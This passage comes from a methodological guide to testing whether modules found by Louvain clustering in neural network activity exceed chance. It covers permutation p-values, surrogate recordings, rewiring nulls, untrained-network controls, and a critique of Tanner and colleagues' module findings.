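The procedure usually converges quickly because a co-assignment matrix has sharper blocks than the original correlations. Some researchers also delete weak entries before clustering again. Raghav and colleagues ran Louvain 10,000 times at each value of γ and kept only pairs that shared a group in at least a quarter of the runs. How strict this cut-off is depends on the number of groups. Random partitions into two equal groups put a given pair together about half the time, so the cut-off removes very little. It is much stricter with ten equal groups, where a pair ends up together by chance only about 9% of the time.

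Betzel warns that the method assumes that one representative partition exists and that every unit belongs somewhere in it. Neither is true of the ring of six units. If its five best partitions turn up equally often, neighbours share a group in 60% of runs, units two steps apart in 20%, and opposite units never. The co-assignment matrix is again a ring without boundaries, and its best partitions are the three ways to cut the ring into two groups of three.

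In practice the counts are never exactly equal, and whichever of these three appears slightly more often in one round scores highest in the next. A search that finds the highest score will then return it every time, so all the runs agree on a boundary that was determined by chance. Publishing the first co-assignment matrix alongside the consensus makes this uncertainty visible through values such as 0.6 and 0.2. It may be more honest to leave units unassigned if they switch groups from run to run.

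### Comparing separately trained networks

All of these measures require both partitions to cover the same units. This is simple for one network on two tasks, once the researcher leaves out units that are silent on one of them, and usually for a network before and after a little further training. But if two networks start from different random weights, unit 17 in one does not correspond to unit 17 in the other, because reordering the units of a layer, along with their weights, leaves a network's behaviour unchanged. An ARI computed by matching unit numbers would be close to 0 even if both networks had learned the same modules.

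The units therefore need to be matched. One method is to run both networks on the same inputs, correlate every unit in one with every unit in the other, and find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. Standard algorithms can find this pairing exactly for thousands of units. The ARI then compares the two partitions across the matched pairs.

However, matching units by activity makes some agreement inevitable. If units 1 and 2 of one network are strongly correlated, their best partners in the other are likely to be correlated too, and therefore to share a module. The ARI between matched networks thus tends to be above 0 even when the modules are arbitrary divisions of a continuum. A fair comparison repeats the whole procedure, including the matching, on pairs of networks that should have no modules in common, such as untrained ones. The study should also report how well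 the matched units correlate, because the algorithm will find a partner for every unit even when the match is poor.

Comparing modules instead of units avoids having to match units one to one. A researcher can average the activity within each module and correlate these averages across networks on shared inputs, or test whether disabling a module has the same effect in both networks. They can also pool the units of both networks into one correlation matrix and partition them together, so that a module can include units from both. Betzel describes a related method, multilayer modularity, which partitions several networks at once and keeps the group labels consistent. In its usual form, it links each unit to its own copy in the other networks, so it still requires matching.

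### Testing an ARI by permutation

The shuffling behind the chance correction also provides a significance test. The researcher keeps one partition fixed, shuffles the labels of the other among the units, recalculates the ARI, and repeats this perhaps 10,000 times. The p-value is the number of shuffles with an ARI at least as high as the observed one, plus 1, divided by the total number of shuffles plus 1. Adding 1 to both counts ensures that the p-value is never zero.

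With six units, we can list every possible shuffle. When one partition has groups of three and three and the other has groups of two and four, 40% of the shuffles give the ARI of 0.32 found when one unit moved, so p = 0.4. If both partitions have two groups of three, even a perfect match has p = 0.1, because two of the 20 ways to assign the labels reproduce the groups, so no result can be significant at the usual 5% level.

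With a hundred units, by contrast, even a weak similarity can be statistically significant. For two partitions into four groups of 25, any ARI above about 0.03 is significant at the 5% level. An ARI of 0.10 would easily be significant, even though it leaves almost half the units in a different group, as the earlier table shows. The p-value is only evidence about whether two partitions are unrelated, so the ARI needs to be reported with it.

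The test is also valid only if the two partitions could have been unrelated. Two Louvain runs on the same matrix are always related because both are fitted to the same chance correlations, so they often agree far better than shuffled labels do, even when the matrix is pure noise. Testing whether the matrix has any groups requires randomising the activity or the correlations themselves.

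## How can one test whether a partition is better than chance?

Modularity maximisation finds groups with a positive Q in almost any network, including networks with no real groups. *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* (Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, 2004) estimated the highest Q in networks where every pair of nodes has the same chance of a link. Such a network with 200 nodes and a 2% chance has about 400 links. Dividing the nodes at random into seven equal modules would put about 8 links inside each. But so many divisions are possible that one of them typically has about 36 links inside each module, which gives a Q of about 0.49. This is well within the range of 0.3 to 0.7 that Newman and Girvan found in networks with real groups.

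Very regular networks can score even higher. A long chain in which each node links only to its two neighbours has no natural boundaries. Guimerà and colleagues calculated that its highest Q is still about 1 − 2/√S for S nodes, or 0.8 for 100 nodes.

The maximum Q of a random network falls as the network gets denser, roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the average number of links per node (McDiarmid and Skerman, 2025, *Modularity and random graphs*). Most pairs in a correlation matrix have a link, so noise produces a lower Q there than in a sparse network, but real groups do too. If 100 units have nothing in common and a researcher sets their negative correlations to zero, Louvain will still reach a Q of about 0.13, which is higher than the maximum of 0.095 in the earlier example of 100 units in 20 clear groups. A longer recording doesn't lower the Q of noise, because it shrinks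 all the chance correlations by about the same factor and Q depends only on their relative sizes.

The baseline in Q can't rule out chance, because it subtracts only the average weight predicted by features such as the total strength of each unit's links. Individual links vary around this average, and Louvain searches for groups whose links happen to be stronger. This limit also applies to the baseline used by Tanner and colleagues, who write that it preserves the number, weights and total strength of each unit's links and so ensures that the modules are not due to these features. To rule out chance, a study needs a null distribution, which is the distribution of Q values that arise without the structure of interest.

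### Shuffling the labels

Label permutation, introduced above as a test for the ARI, is also the simplest way to get a null distribution for Q. The researcher keeps the matrix fixed and recalculates Q after each shuffle of the labels.

In the six-unit example, there are only ten ways to split the units into two groups of three. The true split has a Q of 0.227. The other nine each put two units from one block with one from the other, and score −0.136. The average of all ten is −0.10. Only the true split scores as high as 0.227, so p = 1/10 = 0.1, which is the smallest p possible with ten splits. With 12 units in two groups of six, there are 462 possible splits, so the smallest possible p is about 0.002.

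The average Q over all shuffles also has a simple formula for any matrix with a zero diagonal:

average Q = −(1 − f) × Σ kᵢ² / (2m)²

where f is the share of all pairs of units that the partition puts together. For the six units this is −(1 − 0.4) × 0.167 = −0.10. For 100 similar units in four equal groups it is about −0.008. Shuffled labels therefore average slightly below zero, whatever structure the matrix has.

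The test is valid if the partition came from a source other than the matrix, such as the connection weights, the known roles of attention heads, or a separate recording. A significant result then means that units in the same group correlate more strongly than units grouped at random.

Shuffling all the labels also treats the units as interchangeable. Attention heads in the same layer tend to correlate because they share an input, so a partition that just reproduced the layers would easily pass. In one of their tests, Li and colleagues shuffle labels only within each layer, which shows whether the groups explain anything beyond the layers.

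### Why the partition must come from other data

If Louvain found the partition in the same matrix, the test is circular. Every shuffle produces another partition of that matrix, and Louvain has already searched for the partition with the highest Q. If it succeeded, no shuffle can score higher, whether the matrix contains real groups or pure noise. In the example of 100 unrelated units, the Q of 0.13 would be about 15 standard deviations above the average shuffle. McDiarmid and Skerman warn that comparing random partitions with one found by a search is likely to give a false positive.

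Using held-out data removes the circularity. The researcher finds the partition in one half of the recording, then calculates its Q in the correlation matrix from the other half. This second Q is called the induced modularity. Shuffling the labels in the second matrix gives a fair null distribution, because the partition was not fitted to that matrix's chance correlations. If the units are unrelated, the induced modularity will be around −0.01, like that of any random grouping. As with the split-half comparison of partitions, the halves should contain different trials or texts.

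A partition can pass this test whenever the correlations are reproducible, even if the units don't form separate groups. Suppose that each of 120 units responds most strongly to one direction, that the directions are evenly spaced around a circle, and that the correlation between two units is the cosine of the angle between their directions, or zero if the cosine is negative. Cutting the circle into three equal arcs gives a Q of about 0.39, and rotating the cuts doesn't change it. A partition found in one half of the data would have almost as high a Q in the other half, and a higher Q than every shuffle. The adjusted Rand index between partitions found separately in the two halves would be better at revealing the lack of separate groups, because noise would often put the cuts in different places.

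### Building surrogate recordings

Another approach is to create surrogate data, artificial activity that keeps some properties of the recording and destroys others. The researcher correlates the surrogate units, runs the complete Louvain search on the result, repeats this for many surrogates, and compares the results with those from the real data. Because the search can fit noise in the surrogates just as it can in the real data, the comparison is not circular even when all the data were used to find the partition.

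A circular shift moves each unit's recording in time by a random amount and joins the end to the beginning, as in the earlier method for setting a limit on noise eigenvalues. Units whose activity changes slowly still do so after the shift, but the units are no longer aligned with one another.

Shifts work poorly if a task repeats on a fixed schedule. If every unit follows the same wave in every trial, the shifts give each unit a random phase, and the correlation between two shifted units is the cosine of their phase difference. These correlations are almost the same as those in the circle of direction-tuned units, so the surrogates would have a Q of around 0.4 and the test could miss real modules. One can instead shuffle the order of the trials separately for each unit. This preserves each unit's average response within a trial, so the test detects only correlations beyond those due to common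 timing. For text, shifting by a whole number of context windows similarly preserves any effect of a token's position in its window.

Phase randomisation is another option. A Fourier transform writes a recording as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude and a phase (its position along the time axis). Prichard and Theiler (1994) describe the standard method in *Generating surrogate data for time series with several simultaneously measured variables*. It gives each wave a new random phase, keeps its amplitude, and adds the waves back together. The resulting surrogate has the same mixture of fast and slow changes as the original.

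A phase-randomised surrogate generally doesn't have the same distribution of values as the original signal. The surrogate is a sum of many waves with random phases, so its values tend towards a bell curve, while a neuron that is usually silent has mostly zeros and a few large values. Two such neurons can correlate strongly by chance if one large value coincides, and bell-shaped surrogates underestimate how often this happens. Li and colleagues describe their phase-randomised surrogates as preserving each head's distribution of values, but preserving it requires an additional step that adjusts the amplitudes, which Prichard and Theiler apply.

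The random phases must also be drawn independently for each unit. Prichard and Theiler's main proposal is to add the same random phases to every signal, which preserves the phase differences between signals and therefore all their correlations. They wanted this property to test whether brain recordings contain nonlinear structure, but it makes the method useless for testing modules, because every surrogate would have the same correlation matrix as the original and therefore the same Q.

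If a partition scores higher than those found in surrogates with independent units, this shows only that some units have related activity, which is almost certain in a trained network whose units receive common inputs. A test for modules needs surrogates whose units also have related activity.

### Surrogates that keep part of the shared structure

A useful next step is to preserve one signal that all units share. The researcher measures how strongly each unit follows this signal, keeps that part of its activity in place, and circularly shifts the rest. In the six-unit example, the average correlation is 0.44, which a single shared signal could produce for every pair. In a very long recording, the surrogates would then have nearly equal links between all pairs. The best Q for such a network is 0, so the real value of 0.227 would be clearly higher than the surrogate values.

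The shared signal needs checking before it goes into the surrogates. If it is the largest principal component, and that component contrasts two opposing modules, the surrogates will reproduce both modules and the real Q will not stand out from theirs. This result would show that the data are compatible with units varying along a single scale, which need not have a gap in the middle, though the groups may still be useful.

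*Configuration model for correlation matrices preserving the node strength* similarly generates surrogates from a statistical model that keeps each unit's total correlation but is otherwise as random as possible. Each surrogate uses as many samples from the model as the original recording had, so it has a realistic amount of noise. When the model also supplied the baseline inside Q, Louvain found a significantly higher Q in all five real datasets (a questionnaire, two brain scans and two stock markets) than in 1,000 surrogates of each. The paper suggests that this was because long recordings leave little variation among the surrogates, so even a small departure from the model becomes significant. Fitting the model is also slow and often fails when there are fewer samples than units. The largest matrix in the paper has 500 rows.

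The questionnaire study *Community detection in subject-subject networks from psychometrics data* uses people as units and describes each by scores on a few underlying factors. It makes each surrogate by redrawing every factor's scores independently, which keeps their distributions but breaks the relationships between factors, and then reruns the Leiden algorithm. On artificial data, Q was significant for all eight mixtures of groups but not for either of the two homogeneous populations, even when one factor dominated. In real answers to the HEXACO personality questionnaire, the algorithm found four communities, but neither Q nor any of three other measures of group structure differed significantly from the surrogates. In answers to the Big Five Inventory, the three other measures were significant but Q was not. The choice of statistic can therefore change the conclusion, so researchers should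 choose the statistic before looking at the results.

A stricter kind of surrogate keeps all the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, and therefore the number and strength of the patterns that units share, but changes which units take part in each pattern. *Organization and hierarchy of the human functional brain network* (2017) made 100 such matrices for the human brain using a series of rotations, each mixing two rows and the corresponding columns. The paper uses this method because some standard ways to randomise a matrix can produce something that is not a correlation matrix. A correlation matrix must be symmetric, with 1s on the diagonal, values between −1 and 1 elsewhere, and no negative eigenvalues.

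Comparison with rotated data comes closest to testing whether the units form separate groups. If they do, each unit should take part in the shared patterns in one of a few distinct ways, whereas rotation tends to spread the units out. The circle of direction-tuned units would not pass this test if negative correlations were kept, because rotation only scatters the units around the circle again.

However, rotation doesn't preserve the average correlation. In the six-unit example, the average would fall from 0.44 to around zero, so the usual baseline could fail for the surrogates. The brain study avoided problems with signs by squaring every correlation before comparing. Researchers who need the signs can remove the global signal from both the real and surrogate data, then use a constant baseline.

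Even when surrogates show convincingly that Q is higher than chance would produce, the partition that reached it may still be uncertain. McDiarmid and Skerman give the example of two clusters joined by a single link. Deleting that link, which might be an error in the data, can change whether the best partition keeps the clusters together. The highest Q is more stable, because deleting a given share of a network's links changes it by less than twice that share.

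### Why rewiring is too lenient

Network scientists usually randomise the links themselves. They take two links, such as 1–2 and 3–4, replace them with 1–4 and 3–2, and repeat this many times. Every node keeps its number of links, but any groups disappear. They then run Louvain on the rewired networks.

If every pair of units has a link, as in a full correlation matrix, no such swap is possible because the new links already exist, so researchers need to delete some links first. Li and colleagues, for example, include a test that swaps links among the positive correlations only. In a weighted network, swapping links can also change a unit's total link weight. Rubinov and Sporns reassign the weights after rewiring so that each unit's total stays close to its original value. In their simulations, the original and new totals correlated above 0.9 for networks of at least 100 units.

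Methods that aim to preserve these totals vary in how well they do it. *Is Newborn Wiring Special?* (2026) compares two of them on maps of connections between 83 brain regions. A shortcut that gives the largest weights to the links between the strongest nodes reproduced the totals with a correlation of only 0.88. A slower search that repeatedly rearranged the weights to reduce the error reached 0.9998 and took only about 0.3 seconds per network. Studies should measure and report what their rewired networks preserve.

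Even when rewiring matches these totals perfectly, it treats the links as independent, so it breaks up the triangles that correlation networks contain whether or not they have modules. *Mesoscopic Structure of the Stock Market and Portfolio Optimization* (2021) rejects this way of randomising correlation matrices for the same reason.

With few samples, noise can look structured when compared with shuffled correlations. A correlation matrix of 100 unrelated units recorded over 100 independent samples has a largest eigenvalue of about 4. Shuffling the correlations among pairs of units lowers it to about 3. The original matrix therefore tends to look more modular than its shuffled versions, even though neither has groups.

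Hosseini and Kesler (2013), in *Influence of Choice of Null Network on Small-World Parameters*, tested how the choice of null affects another measure, small-worldness, which rises when a node's neighbours also tend to be linked to each other. They correlated the volumes of 90 brain regions across 28 young survivors of leukaemia and, separately, across 31 healthy young people, then compared each group's network with three kinds of null network. The choice of null changed the apparent size of the differences between the two groups and, in denser networks, their direction. They concluded that none of the three was perfect. Q, which they didn't measure, also depends on how the links cluster.

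Rewiring also can't distinguish groups from a continuous scale. One of the networks in *Network-based drug repurposing for MYH9-related nephritis* (Ali, Gili and Caldarelli, 2026) links each of 5,000 drug-like molecules to those closest to it in molecular weight. Louvain divided this network into 154 communities with a Q of 0.985, against an average of 0.366 in rewired versions. Ali and colleagues interpret this as meaningful chemical organisation. But linking molecules to their nearest neighbours on a single scale, such as weight, produces something like the long chain described earlier, which has a high Q without any natural boundaries.

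### Comparing with an untrained network

All the tests so far check whether activity has more structure than some randomised version of it, but they don't show that the structure came from training. An untrained network can have modules too, because its layers and inputs already cause some units to correlate.

The control is a set of networks with the same architecture but new random weights, run on the same inputs and analysed in the same way. Li and colleagues do this with GPT-2 Small, using one untrained copy. Since the architecture, text and method are the same, any difference must come from the weights. But a single copy can't show how much the result varies between sets of random weights. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least 20 untrained networks. A claim about what training generally does also requires several trained networks, since shuffling the activity of one trained network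 10,000 times still gives a sample of only one.

An untrained network could have a higher Q than a trained one, because its random weights may let a few input signals dominate every unit. A trained network with a lower Q may still have useful modules. It also isn't obvious which aspect of training caused a difference in Q. Training another copy of the network on the same inputs with scrambled labels would help to separate the effect of learning this task from the effect of training in general.

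A related test compares the chosen units with others from the same network. Liu asked whether neurons that matter for predicting rare words form modules, and compared their Q with that of 100 random sets of neurons of the same size. The comparison isn't circular, because the chosen neurons and the random sets go through the same search. But it only tests whether the chosen neurons are unusually modular, so the result could be insignificant even if all the neurons in a layer had strong modules.

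### Calculating the p-value

The p-value has the same form as in the test for the ARI. If B surrogates produce b values of Q at least as high as the real one, it is

p = (b + 1) / (B + 1)

Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain the added 1s. If the null hypothesis is true, the real dataset is one more draw from the null distribution, so its Q is equally likely to have any rank among the B + 1 values from the real dataset and the B surrogates. The chance that it ranks highest is 1/(B + 1), and the p-value cannot be smaller than this. This minimum is about 0.001 with 1,000 surrogates and 0.0001 with 10,000.

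Using b/B instead makes false positives more common. With 20 surrogates and a threshold of 5%, the false positive rate is actually 2/21, or 9.5%. The error shrinks as B grows, but is still serious if a study runs many tests. In an example from Phipson and Smyth, 30,000 genes are tested with 1,000 permutations each. Even if no gene had any effect, about 30 would receive a p-value of exactly zero, which would remain significant after any correction for the number of tests.

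Ali and colleagues report both p = 0 and p < 0.001 from 50 rewired networks. The smallest p-value that 50 networks can support is 1/51, or about 0.02.

The p-value should also count shuffles that tie with the observed score. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) shows that the formula is exact when the random permutations all differ from one another and from the original. With six units there are only ten splits, so 10,000 random shuffles will hit the true one about 1,000 times. Counting these ties gives the correct p of about 0.1, while counting only the shuffles that score strictly higher gives 0.0001. Rounding errors in the last decimal place can also hide ties, so code should treat nearly equal values as ties.

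### Z-scores and repeated Louvain runs

Many papers also report a z-score, which is the difference between the real Q and the average null value, divided by the standard deviation of the null values. Converting it to a p-value assumes that the null values follow a normal distribution. For the six units, the standard deviation is 0.109 and z is 3.0. Under a normal distribution, p would be about 0.001, but the correct value is 0.1.

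The normality assumption is usually less wrong for larger networks, but it is still risky for extreme values, because each surrogate's Q is the maximum from a search, and maxima often have a long upper tail. Without assuming a shape for the distribution, z = 5 guarantees only that p is below 0.04. The z-score also isn't a good measure of how modular a network is. In the molecular-weight network it is about 300, mainly because the rewired networks hardly differ from one another. The difference between the real Q and the average null Q is easier to interpret.

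Louvain's randomness adds another source of variation. If a study keeps the best of 100 runs on the real data but runs Louvain only once on each surrogate, the comparison unfairly favours the real data. The number of runs and the way of combining them should be the same for both. *Community detection in subject-subject networks from psychometrics data* instead calculates a p-value for each of 100 runs on the real data and averages them, which makes the test more conservative when the runs disagree. However, its formula omits the added 1s, so with 150 surrogates a reported value below 1/151 (about 0.007) shouldn't count as stronger evidence than 1/151.

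### Testing many resolutions or layers

When a study tests Q at 16 values of γ, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 56% if the tests were independent and no structure existed. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/16 = 0.003125. Reaching that threshold requires at least 319 surrogates.

The number of surrogates needed, B, grows with the number of tests. Testing 16 values of γ in each of 32 layers makes 512 tests, so the corrected threshold is 0.05/512, or 0.0000977. The smallest possible p-value from 10,000 surrogates is 0.0000999, so no result could pass, however strong the modules were. Researchers should do this calculation before choosing B.

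Bonferroni is also stricter than necessary, because the results at neighbouring values of γ are usually similar. A better method treats the choice of γ as part of the search. It converts Q at each γ to a z-score and keeps the largest, then does the same for every surrogate. Comparing the real maximum with the surrogate maxima gives a single p-value. This p-value doesn't assume a normal distribution, because the z-scores only put the Q values on the same scale. The same method works across layers if each surrogate covers all of them.

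### A complete procedure

The procedure below combines a surrogate test of the search with a held-out test of a particular partition.

```
input: activity X, a method for making surrogates,
       a list of gammas, R Louvain runs, B surrogates

function score(data)
    correlate the units exactly as in the main analysis
    for each gamma
        run Louvain R times and take the average Q
    return one Q for each gamma

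PART 1: does the real search beat the same search on surrogates?
s[0] = score(X)
for b = 1 to B
    s[b] = score(a new surrogate of X)
for each gamma
    mean, sd = mean and sd of Q at this gamma over s[0] ... s[B]
    for b = 0 to B
        z[b, gamma] = (Q of s[b] at this gamma - mean) / sd
for b = 0 to B
    top[b] = largest z[b, gamma] over all gammas
count = number of b from 1 to B with top[b] >= top[0]
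p1 = (count + 1) / (B + 1)

PART 2: does this partition hold in new data?
split X into halves with different trials or texts
g = partition found in the first half, including the choice of gamma
q[0] = Q of g in the matrix of the second half
for b = 1 to B
    q[b] = Q in that same matrix after shuffling the labels of g
count = number of b from 1 to B with q[b] >= q[0]
p2 = (count + 1) / (B + 1)

report: p1, p2, the real and average null Q at each gamma,
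        the group sizes, R, B and the kind of surrogate
```

With 1,000 surrogates, 16 values of γ and 20 runs, the first part needs about 320,000 runs of Louvain. If each run takes a hundredth of a second, they take just under an hour on one processor. The second part involves no searching after the first half, so it takes far less time.

A small p-value rejects only the null that produced it, so the choice of null should follow from the question.

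| Question | Suitable null | What it keeps | What could still explain a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do these groups hold in new data? | Shuffled labels on held-out data | The matrix and the group sizes | A continuum with arbitrary cuts |
| Is the activity of any units related? | Circular shifts or independent phase randomisation | How quickly each unit's activity changes | One input that drives every unit |
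| Are units related beyond the timing of trials? | Trial order shuffled separately for each unit | Each unit's average response in a trial | A shared signal that varies between trials |
| Is there more than one shared signal? | Surrogates with one shared signal | How strongly each unit follows that signal | Several overlapping signals without separate groups |
| Do the shared patterns separate units into groups? | Surrogates with the same eigenvalues | The number and strength of the patterns | A difference in average correlation |
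| Does a network of physical links have modules? | Rewired links | The number of links of each node | A chain or other continuous layout |
| Did training change the modularity? | Untrained networks on the same inputs | Architecture, inputs and method | A general effect of training, unrelated to the task |
| Is a chosen set of units unusually modular? | Random sets of the same size | The network and its inputs | Another way in which the chosen units differ, such as how active they are |

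## What has the method found in small trained networks?

The fullest application of the procedure to small trained networks is a 2023 paper by Tanner and colleagues, revised in October 2024. They damaged the modules they found, compared them with the networks' weights, and looked for where the modules came from.

The two opposing modules in Tanner and colleagues' decision network generally reappeared when the researchers trained 100 more networks on the same task. They again compared each module's average activity with the running difference between the two streams. The correlations averaged 0.73 for one module and −0.74 for the other, with standard deviations of 0.25 and 0.21, so the pattern must have been much weaker in some networks than in others. The modules' activity also followed that of the two output units, with average correlations of 0.79 and 0.78.

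They also trained networks on a go/no-go task, in which the network receives a "go" or a "no-go" signal, waits through a delay, and then has to indicate which signal it received. Louvain with signed modularity again found four modules, and the average activity of two of them correlated with the output units at 0.72 and 0.73.

### Damaging one module at a time

Tanner and colleagues tested whether the outputs depend on the modules by setting the weights from one module to the output units to zero and leaving everything else intact. Cutting off module 1 in the decision network reduced accuracy to nearly 0% on trials where stream 1 was the right answer but did not change it on trials where stream 2 was. Cutting off module 2 had the opposite effect. In the go/no-go network, cutting off one module reduced accuracy on go trials only.

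The result in the decision network has the form of a double dissociation, but it is weaker evidence of separate jobs than that form suggests. Both modules track the same running difference with opposite signs, so the evidence is still present in the module that remains after the cut. Accuracy was near 0% on one kind of trial and high on the other, which means that the network gave the same answer almost every time. A network without the evidence would be right about half the time on both kinds. The network's answer is whichever output unit is more active, so the cut probably removed most of the drive to one of them, which means that the outputs do use the module.

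The experiment also doesn't test where the boundary between the modules lies. Any split that put most of the units favouring stream 1 in the same module would probably have given a similar result. Moving the borderline units to the other module and repeating the cut would show whether the exact boundary matters.

Tanner and colleagues also damaged connections between the recurrent units. They first held one stream's input at a high value, which pushed the network into a state strongly favouring that stream. They then removed the positive connections within one group of units, strongest first, and measured how far the state moved back towards the point where the answer would change. In 100 networks, damaging one group mainly weakened the response to stream 1, and damaging the other mainly weakened the response to stream 2. However, they had defined the groups by the signs or relative sizes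 of the input weights, so the experiment is evidence about groups in the wiring rather than functional modules.

A third experiment did use functional modules. Tanner and colleagues started the network from 625 different states and recorded its state one step later. They repeated this with each unit disconnected in turn, which gave every unit a list of 625 distances between the intact and damaged outcomes. They then correlated these lists to measure how similar the effects of losing any two units were.

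This similarity correlated with the units' activity correlations at 0.59 in the go/no-go network but only 0.26 in the decision network, where activity correlations accounted for about 7% of the variation in similarity. In both networks, the partition found from activity had a higher Q in the matrix of damage similarities than shuffled partitions did. Units in the same module therefore tend to affect the network in similar ways, though only modestly in the decision network.

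### Applying partitions from other matrices

Tanner and colleagues also took partitions from other sources and calculated their induced modularity in the activity correlation matrix. For one partition, they measured the similarity of each pair of units by the cosine of the angle between their input weight vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. They then ran Louvain on the table of similarities. The resulting partition had a Q of 0.33 in the activity matrix.

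Another partition came from the Jacobian, a table of how much a small change in each unit's activity would alter every unit's activity at the next step. Two units have similar rows if the same changes elsewhere in the network affect them similarly. Averaging the Jacobian over three trials and grouping units with similar rows gave a partition with a Q of 0.31 on the activity matrix.

The example network's Jacobian similarities correlated with its activity correlations at 0.52, which is higher than in most networks. The average was 0.40 over 50 networks trained on the decision task and 0.27 over 50 trained on go/no-go.

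Neither search used the activity correlations, so neither partition could fit chance errors in them, and comparing each partition with 1,000 shuffles of its labels is not circular. The Jacobian depends on the states the network passes through during a trial, so it isn't entirely independent of the recording. But this dependence is part of the relationship being tested, whereas the dependence created by maximising Q in the same matrix is not.

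Tanner and colleagues report p < 10⁻¹⁵ for both partitions, but a p-value counted from 1,000 shuffles cannot be lower than 1/1,001, or about 0.001. They report the same p < 10⁻¹⁵ for a similar test on mouse brains with 100 random partitions, and p = 2.86 × 10⁻⁹ for another test with 1,000. They don't explain how they calculated these values, which presumably come from a formula that assumes some shape for the null distribution.

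The choice of formula makes a large difference. If they fitted a normal distribution to the shuffled values, a p-value of 2.86 × 10⁻⁹ would put the real Q about 5.8 standard deviations above the shuffled mean. If they used a t-test of whether the shuffled mean equals the real Q, the real Q could be as little as 0.19 standard deviations above that mean, which would be unremarkable.

The two main results don't depend on this. With 100 units in a few groups, the Q of shuffled labels averages about zero and typically varies by roughly 0.01, so values of 0.33 and 0.31 are far outside that range. The correct p-value to report would be about 0.001.

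Even so, the test rejects only the idea that the partition and the activity are unrelated. It would be more informative to compare the partition's Q with the highest Q that Louvain can find in the activity matrix itself, which would show how much of the grouping the input weights account for. Tanner and colleagues make this comparison for some simpler networks, and their results complicate the idea of a learned module.

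### Modules without any training

These simpler networks are feed-forward: signals pass from input to output without looping back. Tanner and colleagues connected two input units to 100 output units with random weights and fed in random numbers. The network was not trained on any task, but its output units still formed modules. Grouping the output units only by whether each of their two input weights was positive or negative gave four groups that matched the correlations well.

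The reason is simple when the units just add up their weighted inputs. If the inputs are independent and equally variable, and two units have input weights (a, b) and (c, d), their correlation is

r = (ac + bd) / √[ (a² + b²)(c² + d²) ]

This is the cosine of the angle between the two pairs of weights. Units whose weights point in similar directions have similar activity, whatever task the network performs.

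Tanner and colleagues interpret the changes of sign as the boundaries between modules, but the formula suggests that these boundaries are not special. Units with weights (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) are on opposite sides of a boundary, yet their correlation is 0.98. Units with weights (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1) have the same signs, but their correlation is only 0.20. Grouping by sign works because most units with the same signs have weight vectors that point in roughly the same direction.

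Random weights of this kind point in all directions equally often, so the units form a continuous circle like the direction-tuned units described earlier. If many units are spread evenly around the circle, the four sign groups have a signed modularity, Q*, of about 0.51. Rotating all four boundaries by any angle leaves the score unchanged, and cutting the circle into three equal arcs raises it to about 0.56. A high Q can therefore appear in an untrained network that has no separate groups.

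The sign rule breaks down as inputs are added. Two inputs allow four combinations of signs, but ten allow 1,024, so with 100 output units nearly every unit has its own combination. Tanner, Mansour L. and colleagues (2024) say in a short conference paper, *Discrete boundaries between neural populations in recurrent neural networks*, that the boundaries between neighbouring combinations collapse. They are still investigating why.

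The cosine formula probably explains this. With two inputs and random weights, the average correlation between two units is 0.81 if their weights have the same signs and 0 if one sign differs. With ten inputs, the averages are 0.67 and 0.54, so one difference in sign has much less effect.

Training may still create gaps between groups. In 100 networks trained on the decision task, Tanner and colleagues found that the share of negative input weights rose during training, as did the difference between each unit's two input weights. Q rose from zero when they built such differences into the weights of artificial examples. Measuring whether the directions of the trained weights cluster, with few units in between, would test for gaps more directly than Q does.

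The module a unit joins also depends partly on the network's random starting weights. Tanner and colleagues trained 50 networks that began with identical input weights and 50 that began with different ones. After training, partitions from the networks with identical input weights had a higher adjusted Rand index with one another than partitions from the other networks did. Starting both the input and output weights at the same values also made the partitions more similar.

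A significant partition in a trained network therefore needs to be compared with partitions from untrained networks on the same inputs before it can count as evidence that learning created the modules. Training must still account for much of the modules' role in the task, since an untrained network has no correct decisions for a lesion to disrupt. It seems likely that the input layer produces some of the grouping and that training then makes use of it.

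Changing the training objective can have a much larger effect on modules. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) divides the units of a recurrent network into two groups in advance and trains the network on a memory task. When training also reduced the information shared between the groups, the division's Q in the correlation matrix averaged 0.30 over 20 trials. Without this extra objective, Q was −0.02, about what an arbitrary division would get. Ordinary training had therefore not produced modules that matched the two groups, though a search might have found modules that divided the units differently.

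### Comparison with principal components

Module averages also resemble principal components in how they separate trials. When Tanner and colleagues plotted the network's activity over time against two module averages, trials with different correct answers separated, much as they did in a plot against two principal components.

Four module averages can't summarise a recording more accurately than its first four principal components, which by construction reconstruct it with the smallest squared error that any four curves can achieve. The argument for using modules therefore depends on being able to switch them off.

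The resemblance between the modules and the principal components also isn't evidence that the units form separate groups. A continuous circle of units has two strong principal components and no boundaries, but Louvain would still divide it, and the averages of the resulting groups would follow the same two components.

### Do different digits produce different modules?

In a supplementary experiment, Tanner and colleagues trained a small feed-forward network to recognise handwritten digits. For each digit from 0 to 9, they took ten sets of 100 images and found a partition of the hidden units (those between input and output) for each set. Partitions from two sets of the same digit had a higher adjusted Rand index than partitions from different digits. Among pairs of different digits, 4 and 9, which look alike when handwritten, had the most similar partitions.

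Using several sets of images per digit helps because it shows how much partitions vary when the digit stays the same. The partition clearly carries information about the input, but the resemblance between the partitions for 4 and 9 could come entirely from the images. Pixels that tend to be dark together in a 4 are often dark together in a 9, and even random weights would preserve some of this similarity in the hidden units. Repeating the analysis on an untrained network would show what learning adds.

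The t-test also overstates the significance of the result because it treats the 4,950 pairs of partitions as independent observations, although each of the 100 partitions appears in 99 pairs. A permutation test that shuffles the digit labels among the 100 partitions would avoid this problem.

### Grouping units by the tasks that engage them

Neuroscientists had already found groups of units in recurrent networks by another method. In 2019, they trained individual networks on 20 related tasks each and measured every unit's task variance, which is how much its activity differs between the stimuli within a task. They then grouped units with similar task variances across the 20 tasks into clusters.

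Clustering units by task variance groups those involved in the same tasks, even if they represent opposite things. For example, if one unit is active when a stimulus is on the left and another when it is on the right, their task variances would be the same, so the clustering would put them together. But their activity may be negatively correlated, in which case signed modularity would tend to separate them.

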